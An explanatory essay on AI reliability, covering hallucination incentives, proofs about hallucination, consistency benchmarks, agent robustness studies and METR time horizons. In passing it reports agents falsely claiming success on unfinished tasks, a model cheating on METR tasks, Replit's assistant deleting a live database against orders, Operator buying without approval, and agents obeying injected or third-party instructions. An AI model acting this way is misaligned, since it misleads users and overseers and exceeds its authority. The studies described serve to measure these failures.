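If a model could perfectly separate the facts it had learned from those it had not, abstaining would lose almost no correct answers. In the birthday example, it would abstain on the roughly 20% of questions about people absent from its training data, nearly all of which it would otherwise get wrong. In practice, a model has only an imperfect signal of which answers are wrong. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) compared the probabilities that models gave to the words of correct and incorrect answers. When one correct and one incorrect answer were picked at random, the correct one had the higher probability 73% to 86% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A cutoff based on such a signal removes many false answers but also some true ones.

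Several groups trained models to abstain in 2026. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) rewarded models for saying "I don't know". Moderate rewards cut wrong answers significantly without a severe loss of performance, and worked best in larger models. If the reward were large enough, a model would score highest by never answering.

A fixed penalty in training teaches a model only one level of caution. If a wrong answer loses λ points, the model does best by answering only when its confidence exceeds λ/(1 + λ), so a penalty of 1 sets a 50% threshold for every user. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) instead trained models to follow an explicit confidence target, much as OpenAI had proposed for tests. The models largely kept their general abilities, and their calibration was competitive with other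 methods'. This is encouraging evidence that one model can serve both users who want a best guess and users who want near-certainty, at least on questions with checkable answers.

Changing the model may not be the best way to achieve this, however. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) compared reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards, with a separate program that learned which of the model's answers to release. The clearest success came from the separate program, which released more answers to a set of trivia questions than a simple confidence cutoff did, with a smaller share of them wrong. A developer could add such a program to an existing model. Users can also try stating the rewards and penalties in their prompt, which *I-CALM* (2026) studies without altering the model.

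### Objections to the incentive account

Some critics accept the diagnosis but doubt that companies will act on it. Xing argues in *Why OpenAI’s solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT* that users want a confident answer to any question and would dislike a chatbot that kept declining to answer. A Hacker News reader quoted by InfoQ (2025) said that gpt-5-thinking-mini's figures meant more than half of responses would be "I don't know", and that nobody would use such a product.

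The 52% comes from a small model tested on difficult questions, so it greatly overstates how often an assistant would have to decline everyday requests. There is commercial pressure to answer, because people notice an unhelpful refusal at once but may never discover that a confident answer was false. That pressure is not decisive, since Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which abstains much more than its predecessor.

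Xing also expects the cost of computing to favour quick, overconfident answers, because estimating a model's certainty takes extra processing. This is less convincing for short factual questions, where the model already produces the probabilities that indicate its certainty as it writes the answer. OpenAI adds that it can be easier for a model to identify its limits than to answer correctly. A small model that has learned no Māori can decline a question in Māori, whereas one that has learned a little must assess whether it has learned enough to answer.

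*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues, against the OpenAI account, that hallucination is a property of the architecture and will persist whatever the incentives. It overlooks half of that account, which attributes the original errors to pretraining, not grading. The SimpleQA results also count against the stronger version of this objection, because the newer model's drop in false answers came entirely from abstaining. Behaviour under uncertainty can therefore change a great deal without a gain in knowledge.

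A better-founded criticism is that nobody has shown how much of the problem grading causes. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that the OpenAI paper names two causes, missing knowledge and the reward for guessing, but doesn't separate them by experiment. The 2026 paper's design compares requests for obscure but real publications with requests that have no true answer. A model is about equally unable to recall a correct reference in both cases, but what counts as an honest answer differs. Without such comparisons, the claim that right-or-wrong tests sustain hallucination is only a plausible inference from what the scoring rewards.

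### What the inevitability proofs assume

Kalai and Vempala warn readers not to conclude from their paper that hallucination is inevitable, although its title suggests this. Journalists and researchers have often cited mathematical results as proof of that claim. Kalai and Vempala's bound on hallucination applies to calibrated models that write about arbitrary facts, and it assumes that the training data gives no clue about which unseen claims are true. They expect post-training to reduce hallucination by making the model less calibrated.

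Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, found that giving up calibration would not be enough to eliminate hallucination. Their analysis depends on "innovation", the probability that a model produces a statement absent from its training data. Because they assume all the training data is true, a model can hallucinate only by innovating, and a model that innovates will almost certainly hallucinate. More training data can't eliminate the problem while innovation continues.

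But the second half of the result assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That is reasonable for strangers' birthdays but not for sums, because a model that has learned the rules of addition can correctly add two numbers it has never seen together. A model that only repeats statements from its training data or says "I don't know" also doesn't hallucinate, because it makes no new claims.

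Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, used a different method, the diagonal argument with which Georg Cantor showed that some infinite sets are larger than others. It runs as follows:

1. List every language model, at every stage of its training, as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on.
2. List every possible question as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on.
3. Define the "true" answer to s₀ as something other than what h₀ answers, the true answer to s₁ as something other than what h₁ answers, and so on down the list.

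Every model on the list is now wrong about at least one question. If the true answer to each question must also differ from the answers of all earlier models, every model is wrong about infinitely many questions.

The proof is valid, but the "truth" in it is a function built to contradict the models. This function need not resemble anything a person would ask about, and the proof does not establish how often models err on real questions. Xu and colleagues also assume that a model learns only from examples of questions and correct answers. They acknowledge that the theorem does not apply to a model that receives outside information from a database or search engine, and that a model can avoid hallucinating by never answering.

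In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) showed that a model can have infinitely many possible errors and still make them extremely rarely. For example, a model that fails on every question longer than a billion characters and no others fails on infinitely many questions, but nobody will ever ask one. The researchers proved that enough good training data can bring the probability of hallucination arbitrarily close to zero, even where the diagonal argument holds. This is possible in principle, but because the proof assumes nothing about patterns in language or in the facts, the amount of data needed could far exceed what exists.

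So neither theorem supports a fixed minimum error rate for chatbots. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) wrongly claims that fundamental limits guarantee a baseline rate of hallucination. *New sources of inaccuracy* cites Kalai and Vempala to support a non-zero rate "regardless of how they are used", but their bound covers only calibrated models.

A system that never hallucinates is easy to build. OpenAI describes one that combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator. It answers questions in the database, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and calculations such as 3 + 8, and says "I don't know" to everything else. None of the bounds above applies to it, but almost nobody would want it as an assistant. The practical question is how many questions a system can answer while keeping errors acceptably rare.

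Letting a model search improves that trade-off, because a search can find a birthday that appeared only once in the training data. But when the search finds nothing, the model still has an incentive to guess if the test gives no credit for abstaining.

### Do the same limits apply to people?

The singleton argument rests on missing information, so its limit applies to any learner that has to answer. Someone who has never come across a stranger's birthday has at best a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it. The diagonal argument would also apply to people if a computer could in principle reproduce how the brain answers questions, which philosophers dispute. The diagonal argument therefore can't show that language models are inherently less reliable than people.

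People differ from base models mainly in their goals. A base model learns to predict text, and Kalai and Vempala expect that even a superintelligent model would hallucinate if prediction were its only goal. People don't usually try to reproduce the statistics of everything they have read, and they can say that they don't know. They do bluff in exams that don't penalise it, as OpenAI points out, but outside school they learn that making things up has consequences.

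People also make false statements without bluffing when they remember something that did not happen. A reader's comment on the blog Astral Codex Ten cites two brain-imaging studies, from 2001 and 2004, in which brain activity differed between true and false memories even when people endorsed both. That is weak evidence about everyday errors, but researchers find something similar in language models, whose word probabilities often differ between right and wrong answers that sound equally confident. Both people and models can have an internal sign of an error that does not affect what they say.

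## Do models succeed every time at tasks they can do?

The best language models of late 2026 answer elementary questions correctly almost every time. Leading agents succeed on every attempt at only about half of office and household tasks, such as changing a booking or checking a bill. Some failures are due to chance, but a model often fails at the same question, or in the same awkward situation, on every attempt, and running it again does not help in those cases.

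### Sixteen correct answers out of sixteen

Humanity's First Exam, Google's set of 544 elementary questions, consists of 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. To pass a family, a model must answer each question correctly on all four attempts, so one mistake in 16 answers fails the family (Faisal, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, 2026).

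Each model answered every question six times, without web search or code, and Kelly and colleagues estimated its chance of passing from those runs. Pass^k is a strict measure. The usual way to estimate it for four runs is to take all 15 ways of choosing four runs out of six and count the share that contain no mistake. If the model gets a question wrong once, only five of the 15 choices contain no mistake, so the question scores a third. With two wrong answers it scores one fifteenth, and with three it scores zero. A family's score is the product of its four questions' scores, so a single mistake in 24 answers lowers it from 1 to a third.

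OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best of the 18 models, answering 97.8% of questions correctly on a single attempt and passing 92.4% of families. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed 80.5% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7%. When one success was enough to pass a family, Astra scored 100% and the weakest model almost 99%. Under the strict rule, the weakest model passed only 18.6%, so it had the ability that nearly every family tests but seldom used it consistently.

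Astra's answers were right 97.8% of the time, and it passed 92.4% of the families, which required getting all 16 answers in a family right. If each answer had an independent 97.8% chance of being right, Astra would have passed only about 70% of the families (0.978^16). It passed far more because its mistakes were clustered in the same families. Calculating the success rate for each answer from the 92.4% while assuming independence would therefore overestimate it, at about 99.5% (0.995^16 is about 0.92).

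A rough count shows how tightly Astra's mistakes cluster. Over six runs of 544 questions, it got about 72 of 3,264 answers wrong and lost score equivalent to about ten question families. That is about seven wrong answers per lost family, slightly more than the six answers it gave to each question. The simplest pattern that fits is that about ten families each contained one variant that Astra got wrong nearly every time, while it answered almost everything else correctly. The totals would also fit if Astra got two or three variants in some families wrong about half the time, but they rule out mistakes scattered evenly over the exam.

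Kim, Gu and colleagues found a similar pattern in school mathematics. They tested smaller models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on word problems whose details can vary, and on some problems the failures were systematic rather than random. By concentrating their tests on the versions most likely to fail, they needed up to 156 times fewer runs than with evenly spread tests.

Mistakes that fall on the same tasks each time are easier to manage than scattered ones if a user can learn which tasks those are. A user could learn this about the imaginary model A, which always failed at the same tenth of its tasks. On this exam, however, the failing variant looks almost the same as three questions that the model answers correctly. Someone who had watched a model correctly count the mugs in three pictures would have no reason to doubt its count in the fourth, and asking it again would usually produce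 the same wrong number.

The exam has only 136 families, so the scores also have a sizeable margin of error. Kelly and colleagues estimated it by drawing families at random, with replacement, and recalculating the scores 10,000 times, according to Rojas (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. A simpler calculation, which treats each family as a pass or a fail, gives a margin of roughly 4 or 5 points either side of Astra's 92.4%. A lead of two or three points could therefore easily be due to chance, but Astra's 12-point lead over Carbon is unlikely to be.

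### Pictures, reasoning time and people

Most of the remaining mistakes involve images. Rojas reports that 79 of the families (316 questions) combine text with a picture and 57 (228 questions) use text alone. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. Misjudged positions, directions and paths accounted for 31% and miscounted objects for 23%. Only 58% of the questions include a picture, so the average picture question produced at least about twice as many wrong answers as the average text question.

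Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text and symbols. This is likely because a model can check its work on a text question by writing out the steps, such as spelling a word letter by letter, but if it misreads a picture, its reasoning will start from that mistake. The exam's results therefore don't show that a text-only assistant fails as often. They also suggest that developers will need to improve models' vision, not just lengthen their reasoning, to eliminate the remaining failures.

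Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters answered each of the exam's original questions correctly, and that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. This supports the claim that the questions are easy for people, though the raters got about one answer in eleven wrong. These results are not a human baseline for the main measure, because a single attempt at an original question does not show how often a person would give 16 correct answers to a whole family.

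Google describes significant progress on the exam within six months, but Kelly and colleagues chose the questions in a way that exaggerates it. In May and June 2026, they accepted an original question only if at least one of a panel of five models failed it: GPT-5.5, Claude's Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, and the Pro and Flash-Lite versions of Gemini 3.1. Some of those failures will have been bad luck that would not recur on a second test. Nobody selected questions because GPT-6.2 Astra had failed them, so a newer model like it would tend to outscore the panel even if it were no more reliable. Some of the progress is probably real, but the exam can't show how much until it has been running for longer.

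Kelly and colleagues also chose only questions where a wrong answer from a leading model would look absurd, and they began by collecting widely shared social media posts about such mistakes. The most widely shared mistakes are not necessarily the ones users encounter most often.

### How to measure reliability apart from accuracy

Questions with one short answer are the easiest to answer consistently. An agent that has to browse, look up records and change them has many more chances to act differently from one run to the next. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 14 models on such work for a February 2026 preprint and 15 for the version published at the International Conference on Machine Learning.

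The researchers used two existing sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that require web browsing, file handling and reasoning over several steps. In τ-bench, the agent does airline customer service, talking to a simulated customer and changing bookings or issuing refunds under the airline's rules. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24.

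Every agent attempted each task five times under the same conditions. The researchers then disturbed the tasks in three ways:

- **Paraphrase:** GPT-4o wrote five rewordings of each instruction with the same meaning.
- **Faults:** tools and connections failed with a probability of 20%.
- **Changed formats:** the names of fields and the layout of data differed from the original.

After each task, the agent was asked how confident it was that it had succeeded. A language model also searched the records of each run for rule violations, such as changing a booking without checking the customer's identity.

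Their score for outcome consistency, (2p − 1)^2, comes from a standard measure of spread. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, the variance of the result is p(1 − p). The variance is zero when the agent always succeeds or always fails, and it reaches its maximum of 0.25 when p is one half. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives the score:

1 − p(1 − p)/0.25 = 1 − 4p + 4p^2 = (2p − 1)^2

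An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five gets a consistency score of 0.36 on that task, and so does one that succeeds in one run out of five. Swapping successes and failures leaves the score unchanged, which keeps consistency separate from accuracy.

However, the score doesn't fully separate consistency from accuracy. If an agent's average accuracy is a, its average consistency can't be lower than (2a − 1)^2. An agent with 60% accuracy could score as low as 0.04, but one with 90% accuracy must score at least 0.64, and one with 99% at least 0.96. An agent that becomes accurate enough must therefore become consistent too, so the score can show a wide gap between the two only while agents still fail a fair share of their tasks.

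Consistency also covers how an agent works. Separate scores measure whether it takes the same kinds of action on each run, whether it takes them in the same order, and whether it uses similar amounts of time and money. The table uses invented figures to illustrate the main measures for the other three properties.

| Property | Measure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Accuracy under disturbance divided by normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1 | A fall from 80% to 72% scores 0.9 |
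| Predictability | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result (the Brier score) | With 90% confidence, a success costs 0.01 and a failure 0.81 |
| Safety | 1 minus the share of tasks with a broken rule times the average severity | Breaches of medium severity (0.5) in 10% of tasks score 0.95 |

The overall reliability score is the average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability. It excludes safety because an average can hide rare disasters. An agent that behaved well 99% of the time and did catastrophic damage the other 1% would have a good average.

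### Small gains on older agents

Overall reliability rose only slightly over the period studied, which was 18 months of model releases in the preprint and 24 months in the published version. It improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's airline tasks are more structured, which makes consistent behaviour easier, whereas open-ended tasks can go wrong in more ways.

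The overall score combines very different trends. Outcome consistency was low for every model. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers attribute this to larger models knowing more ways to solve a task. Varying the order of actions does no harm in creative work, but it is a problem for a bank that has to explain to an auditor how its agent reached a decision.

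The test settings may explain part of the poor result for consistency. The researchers set the temperature to zero to reduce randomness, but reasoning models do not let users change it, so these ran on their default settings. Because more of the newer models are reasoning models, the older models may have had an advantage unrelated to how dependable the underlying model is, though their users could get the same advantage by setting the temperature to zero. Even so, reasoning models were generally more reliable than the others, though not always, and their reliability improved more slowly than their accuracy.

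Calibration improved noticeably, particularly in the Claude models. But discrimination, the ability to give successes higher confidence than failures, improved only on τ-bench. On GAIA it mostly got worse, which made confidence less useful for deciding which results to check. One possible reason is that the newer models no longer make the obvious mistakes, so their remaining failures look more like successes.

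The results for robustness were also uneven. Most agents did nearly as well with faults and changed formats as without them, but many had trouble when an instruction was reworded. The best recent models handled rewording a little better than older ones, but not dependably. Rabanser and colleagues call this counterintuitive, since a failed connection seems a greater obstacle than a synonym. But a failed connection at least produces an error message, while an agent that misreads a reworded instruction gets no such warning.

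The most recent models broke fewer rules, and serious breaches were rare. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common breach. The language model that judged the Princeton tests may have missed some breaches. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary language-model judge with a system that also checked logs and final records, and found that the judge missed 44% of the safety violations. Reading the full conversation between agent and customer should have helped the Princeton judge, but the low breach rates are best taken as minimums.

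Rabanser and colleagues argue that tests like theirs could have given warning of three well-known failures. Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database after being told not to, OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's approval, and a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. A test for actions taken without confirmation might well have exposed Operator's weakness. But the researchers matched the tests to the failures after the fact, so these cases are weak evidence that the scores can predict future failures.

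The newest models in the study, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus, date from late 2025. The study is good evidence that accuracy rose a lot during 2024 and 2025 without an equal rise in reliability, but later agents need to be tested separately.

### Repeating the same office task twenty times

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 18 models 20 times on each of the 507 tasks in their Thinkingbox test. The tasks come from retail, hotels and travel, car insurance, a bank's internal IT support, and a consulting firm's IT and personnel departments. In one task, an employee asks to join the remaining courses for new staff. The model has to find out which courses the employee already has, add only the missing ones, and keep the request open until the employee finishes them.

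A simulated user makes the opening request and gives further details only if the agent asks. The agent must follow a written policy, which is almost 3,700 words long for the travel tasks. When the conversation ends, a program compares the company's records with the required result. The agent passes only if it has made every required change and no others, regardless of the steps it took to get there.

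The last column below, calculated from the published scores, gives the share of each model's successes that came from tasks it solved all 20 times.

| Model | Success on a single attempt | Success on all 20 attempts | Share of successes from tasks always solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 71% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 31% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 21% |

Claude Opus 5's success rate on a single attempt was less than a third higher than that of Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, but it solved more than four times as many tasks every time. Qwen solved 89% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts, including about 78% that it solved only some of the time. Most of Opus 5's successes were on tasks that a company could give it with more confidence.

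This result qualifies the Princeton finding. Low consistency is evidently not a fixed feature of language-model agents, since one model can be far more consistent than another that is only slightly less accurate. The result also supports the researchers' main point that accuracy alone is a poor guide to consistency. However, it doesn't show how fast models are improving, because it compares models from different companies at one point in time.

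A small difference in accuracy can also produce a large difference in success on all 20 attempts. If a model's chance of success at a task rises from 95% to 99%, its chance of succeeding 20 times in a row rises from 36% to 82%. Future models will probably show steep gains on this measure as they become more accurate, and some of the gain will come from higher accuracy alone. To find out whether consistency has also improved, a tester would have to compare models with similar accuracy or look at how success is spread over the tasks.

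The 20 attempts also varied, because the simulated user can reply differently each time. An agent might fail one run because of a phrase that did not occur in another. Thinkingbox therefore tests consistency and robustness to wording together, as real customers would.

Many of the failed attempts ended normally after the agent had made valid changes to the records. An employee might receive confirmation that everything was done when the records listed the wrong course. A company that counted only error messages or unfinished conversations would miss these failures, and the Princeton results on discrimination suggest that asking the agent how sure it was would not reliably find them.

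In other tests from 2026, models also succeeded repeatedly much less often than they succeeded once. ShellBench tests agents on personal tasks such as handling email, calendars and receipts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first but succeeded in all three identical runs on fewer than half of the tasks, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*. Agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta failed more than a third of all attempts. The test includes outdated information and fraudulent emails, so it is harder than tests whose records contain only what the agent needs.

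Claude Opus 4.6 passed 70.4% of Claw-Eval tasks on all three runs, more than any other model, while the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average score. The larger model was more dependable in this pair, unlike in many of the pairs in the Princeton study, so a smaller model is not always more dependable.

More reasoning can help agents repeat a success, but how much depends on the model. Ye and colleagues measured the share of general tasks that a model passed on all three runs. Raising the reasoning budget from low to high increased this share by 23.6 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while GPT-5.4 gained at most 3.7 points.

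### Faults that an average hides

The Princeton agents handled technical faults well, but *Claw-Eval* found that such faults can make agents much less consistent. When Ye and colleagues made tools fail at random, agents still passed roughly the same share of tasks at least once in three runs, but the share they passed all three times fell by as much as 24 percentage points.

The two results are compatible because they come from different measures. Suppose faults lower an agent's chance of success on each task from 95% to 85%.

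| | Without faults | With faults |
|---|---|---|
| Success on one run | 95% | 85% |
| At least one success in three runs | 99.99% | 99.7% |
| Success on all three runs | 86% | 61% |

The Princeton robustness score would be 0.85/0.95, or 0.89, which looks like a modest loss. But for a company that needs the agent to work every time, the success rate would drop by about 24 points. A robustness score can therefore be high even when the loss matters in practice, particularly for tasks the agent repeats every day.

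Changes in the software around an agent can also matter more than the Princeton results suggest, where renaming fields and reordering data had little effect. On ShellBench, the testers changed the whole software environment, which determines what tools and data an agent has and what actions it can take. Meta's Muse Wonder Full succeeded at 56% of tasks in the Pi environment and 38.1% in Claude Code. GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 in Pi but lost to it in Claude Code. The choice of model generally mattered more than the choice of environment, but an agent's success rate may not carry over when a company moves it to new software.

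### When other people's messages get in the way

Most tests of agents take place in a world that contains only what the task needs. In September 2026, Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, measured what happens when that world becomes less cooperative. They took 618 tasks from AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps such as email and payments, and added up to four hazards to each:

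- **Authority:** someone other than the user asks the agent to change the task.
- **Injection:** text in a record tells the agent to do something unrelated.
- **Boundary:** a message invites the agent to change something in an app that the task does not involve.
- **Fault:** a tool returns an error after the agent tries to make a change, without indicating whether the change went through.

In one task, the user asks the agent to change a payment app's password to one the user has picked. A contact emails to say that the password is too short and suggests another. Someone posing as the payment company asks for the new password, and so does a friend. The correct result is the same with or without these messages, so any additional failures come from the messages and not from the difficulty of the task.

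Across 16 models, the average success rate was 69.5% in the clean world and 31.3% with all the hazards present. Claude Fable 5.1 dropped from 96.6% to 56.0%, which was still far above the average. Lia and Dipta report that the strongest models lost the most, which is true in percentage points, but Fable 5.1 lost a smaller share of its successes (42%) than the average model did (about 55%).

Each hazard also appeared alone, which showed what share of previously successful tasks it caused to fail. Requests from other people caused the most failures, at 42.2% on average and 73.3% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In the group of strongest models, they caused 55% of these tasks to fail. The weakest models failed most often because of the ambiguous error, at 34%. Strong models may be more exposed to requests from other people because they are better at identifying a relevant message and acting on it, which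 helps when the message comes from the user.

Repeated attempts recovered little of the loss. For 12 of the 13 models that made four attempts, the best of four attempts with all the hazards present was worse than a single attempt in the clean world. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded at 93% of tasks with one attempt in the clean world but at only 44% with four attempts among the hazards, so it failed all four attempts on more than half of the tasks. The cause was the situation, not an unlucky choice of words, as with the elementary questions that GPT-6.2 Astra gets wrong. The strongest models also became less consistent from run to run on the remaining tasks.

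The agents seldom admitted that they had failed. A grading program flagged a run if the agent reported success on an unfinished task or described an action it had not taken. It flagged 27.4% of runs in the clean world and 61.4% with all the hazards. The agents failed 30.5% of runs in the clean world and 68.7% with the hazards, so if nearly all the flags fell on failed runs, about nine in ten failures came with a false report in both worlds. In that case, the hazards made the agents fail more often but did not make them more likely to misreport a failure.

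The 31.3% average doesn't estimate how often agents succeed in ordinary use, because few errands involve a contradictory email, a planted instruction, an invitation to use the wrong app and an ambiguous error all at once. For most scenarios, Lia and Dipta also added a sentence telling the agent to read the user's texts or emails, to ensure it saw the misleading ones. The failures were still real, because Lia and Dipta had given the agents explicit rules about such cases and checked that following each message would break the user's instructions. A careful human assistant who received Michael's email might have asked the user which password to set.

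The single hazards are more realistic, and the ambiguous error helps explain why agents can handle one kind of fault well and another badly. An agent can safely try again if a connection times out while it is looking something up. But if the timeout comes while it is buying a plane ticket, the purchase may already have gone through, so the agent has to check the bookings before it retries, or the user may end up with two tickets.

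## What happens to errors over long tasks?

Agents fail more often on long tasks than on short ones because they have more chances to make mistakes. Their success rate usually falls more slowly than multiplying the success rates of each step would predict, since agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes. In March 2025, the best models succeeded about half the time at computing tasks that take a skilled person an hour. By November 2026, they succeeded about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. The tasks that models complete 80% of the time are several times shorter, and nobody has reliably measured how short a task must be for models to succeed 99% of the time.

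### The compounding argument

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, is the best-known proponent of the view that small errors add up to failure in language models. If each step independently has a chance e of going wrong, and a single error ruins the result, an attempt of n steps succeeds with probability (1 − e)^n.

| Chance of error per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
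|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |

LeCun applied the formula to the tokens a model writes, and others apply it to an agent's actions. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but it describes real systems only as far as its assumptions hold.

The assumption that nobody can repair an error is often false. A reasoning model can notice a wrong step and go back, and a coding agent can run its program and read the error message. If an agent catches and fixes nine out of ten errors, a 1% error rate per step has the same effect as a 0.1% rate without repairs, and the chance of success over 1,000 steps rises from 0.004% to 37%.

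The 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an extreme example of a long task. If each line had a one-in-a-million chance of containing an error that nobody could fix, the proof would have been correct about once in 24 million attempts. But the proof checker Lean rejects faulty steps, so the author can replace them.

An agent can't fix a mistake that it doesn't notice or can't undo. The argument that errors compound over long tasks is therefore strongest for work that can't be reliably checked.

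The assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful. Suppose that an agent never errs on half of its tasks and errs on 2% of steps in the other half. Its average error rate is still 1%, but it succeeds on 57% of tasks with 100 steps and 50% of tasks with 1,000 steps. When errors cluster in certain tasks, the average success rate on long tasks is higher than the formula predicts.

Errors can also cause more errors. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers. At each turn, the model had to look up some words and add their numbers to a running total, a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. Accuracy per step fell as the turns went on. To find out why, the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, and the models made more new mistakes. Larger models were no less susceptible,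 but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided the problem.

An agent that has just made a mistake is less likely to do the careful work needed to repair it. This lowers the success rate only when the task can still be rescued, because if the first error is fatal, later ones make no difference.

The same study shows why small gains per step matter. If a model gets each step right with probability p, its chance of finishing a task without error falls to one half after ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 138 at 99.5% and 693 at 99.9%. The gain from 99% to 99.5% would hardly show on a test of single steps, yet it doubles the length of task the model can finish half the time. Progress on short tests can therefore seem to be slowing while the length of feasible tasks grows quickly.

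### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. Counting steps is a poor way to compare tasks, because people and models divide up the same work differently. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it is expected to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method:

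1. **Human times:** METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. For some tasks it relies on experts' estimates.
2. **Agent runs:** The agent attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for cheating and correct the scores.
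3. **Curve:** METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time.

If t is the human time, the curve is

success rate = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

The fit chooses h and β. When t equals h, the success rate is 1/2, so h is the 50% horizon. The number β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For a success rate of 80%, (t/h)^β must equal 1/4, which gives

80% horizon = h × 4^(−1/β)

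With β = 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. With β = 0.77, it is about a sixth, so a model with a 50% horizon of five hours would have an 80% horizon of about 50 minutes. Both horizons come from the same curve, so results on very long tasks can tilt the curve and change the estimate for short tasks.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can run. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. A task also counts as long only if it can't easily be split up. METR would count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, whereas debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals the next fault, is a long task.

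A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its chance of success can differ widely from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded in all six attempts at about a third, failed in all six at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had an even chance on every attempt, only about 3% of the tasks would have had the same result all six times.

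### The trend up to November 2026

METR's first release, in March 2025, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In early 2026, METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 (95% interval 107 to 161 days). In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that horizons were doubling about every 110 days. Public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks whose answers a computer can check.

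The growth is far too large to be an artefact of the method, but its exact speed depends on the choice of tasks. METR's old set of tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days for the period since 2023. When METR changed the tasks, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although the models had not changed.

The November update also included work that calls for judgement, and models did worse on it. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the Princeton reliability study, was not surprised that models were weak on open-ended tasks.

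The latest model with a published 80% horizon is an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026. Using METR's data file as of October, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts the model's 50% horizon at 17.4 hours (95% interval 8.5 to 55) and its 80% horizon at 3.1 hours (1.6 to 6.7). Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR warned that the task set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

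Even the human times are uncertain for long tasks. In early 2026, METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the other 26. By April, Lee (2026) was warning in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart might soon be obsolete. METR's new, longer tasks address part of this problem.

Cheating is harder to fix with longer tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that its 50% horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR endorsed none of these figures. The lowest is the most useful to someone who wants to hand over work, because a faked result is a failure and may take longer to discover than an honest failure.

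### A half-life for agents

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simple explanation for why agents succeed less often on longer tasks. In his model, an agent has a constant hazard, so its risk of failing in the next minute of human-equivalent work is the same no matter how far it has got. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way. The model is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of steps.

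If T is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

success rate = 2^(−t/T)

A task of length T succeeds half the time, one of length 2T a quarter of the time, and one of length 3T an eighth of the time. To find the 80% horizon, set the success rate to 0.8 and take logarithms:

2^(−t/T) = 0.8  
t/T = ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.322

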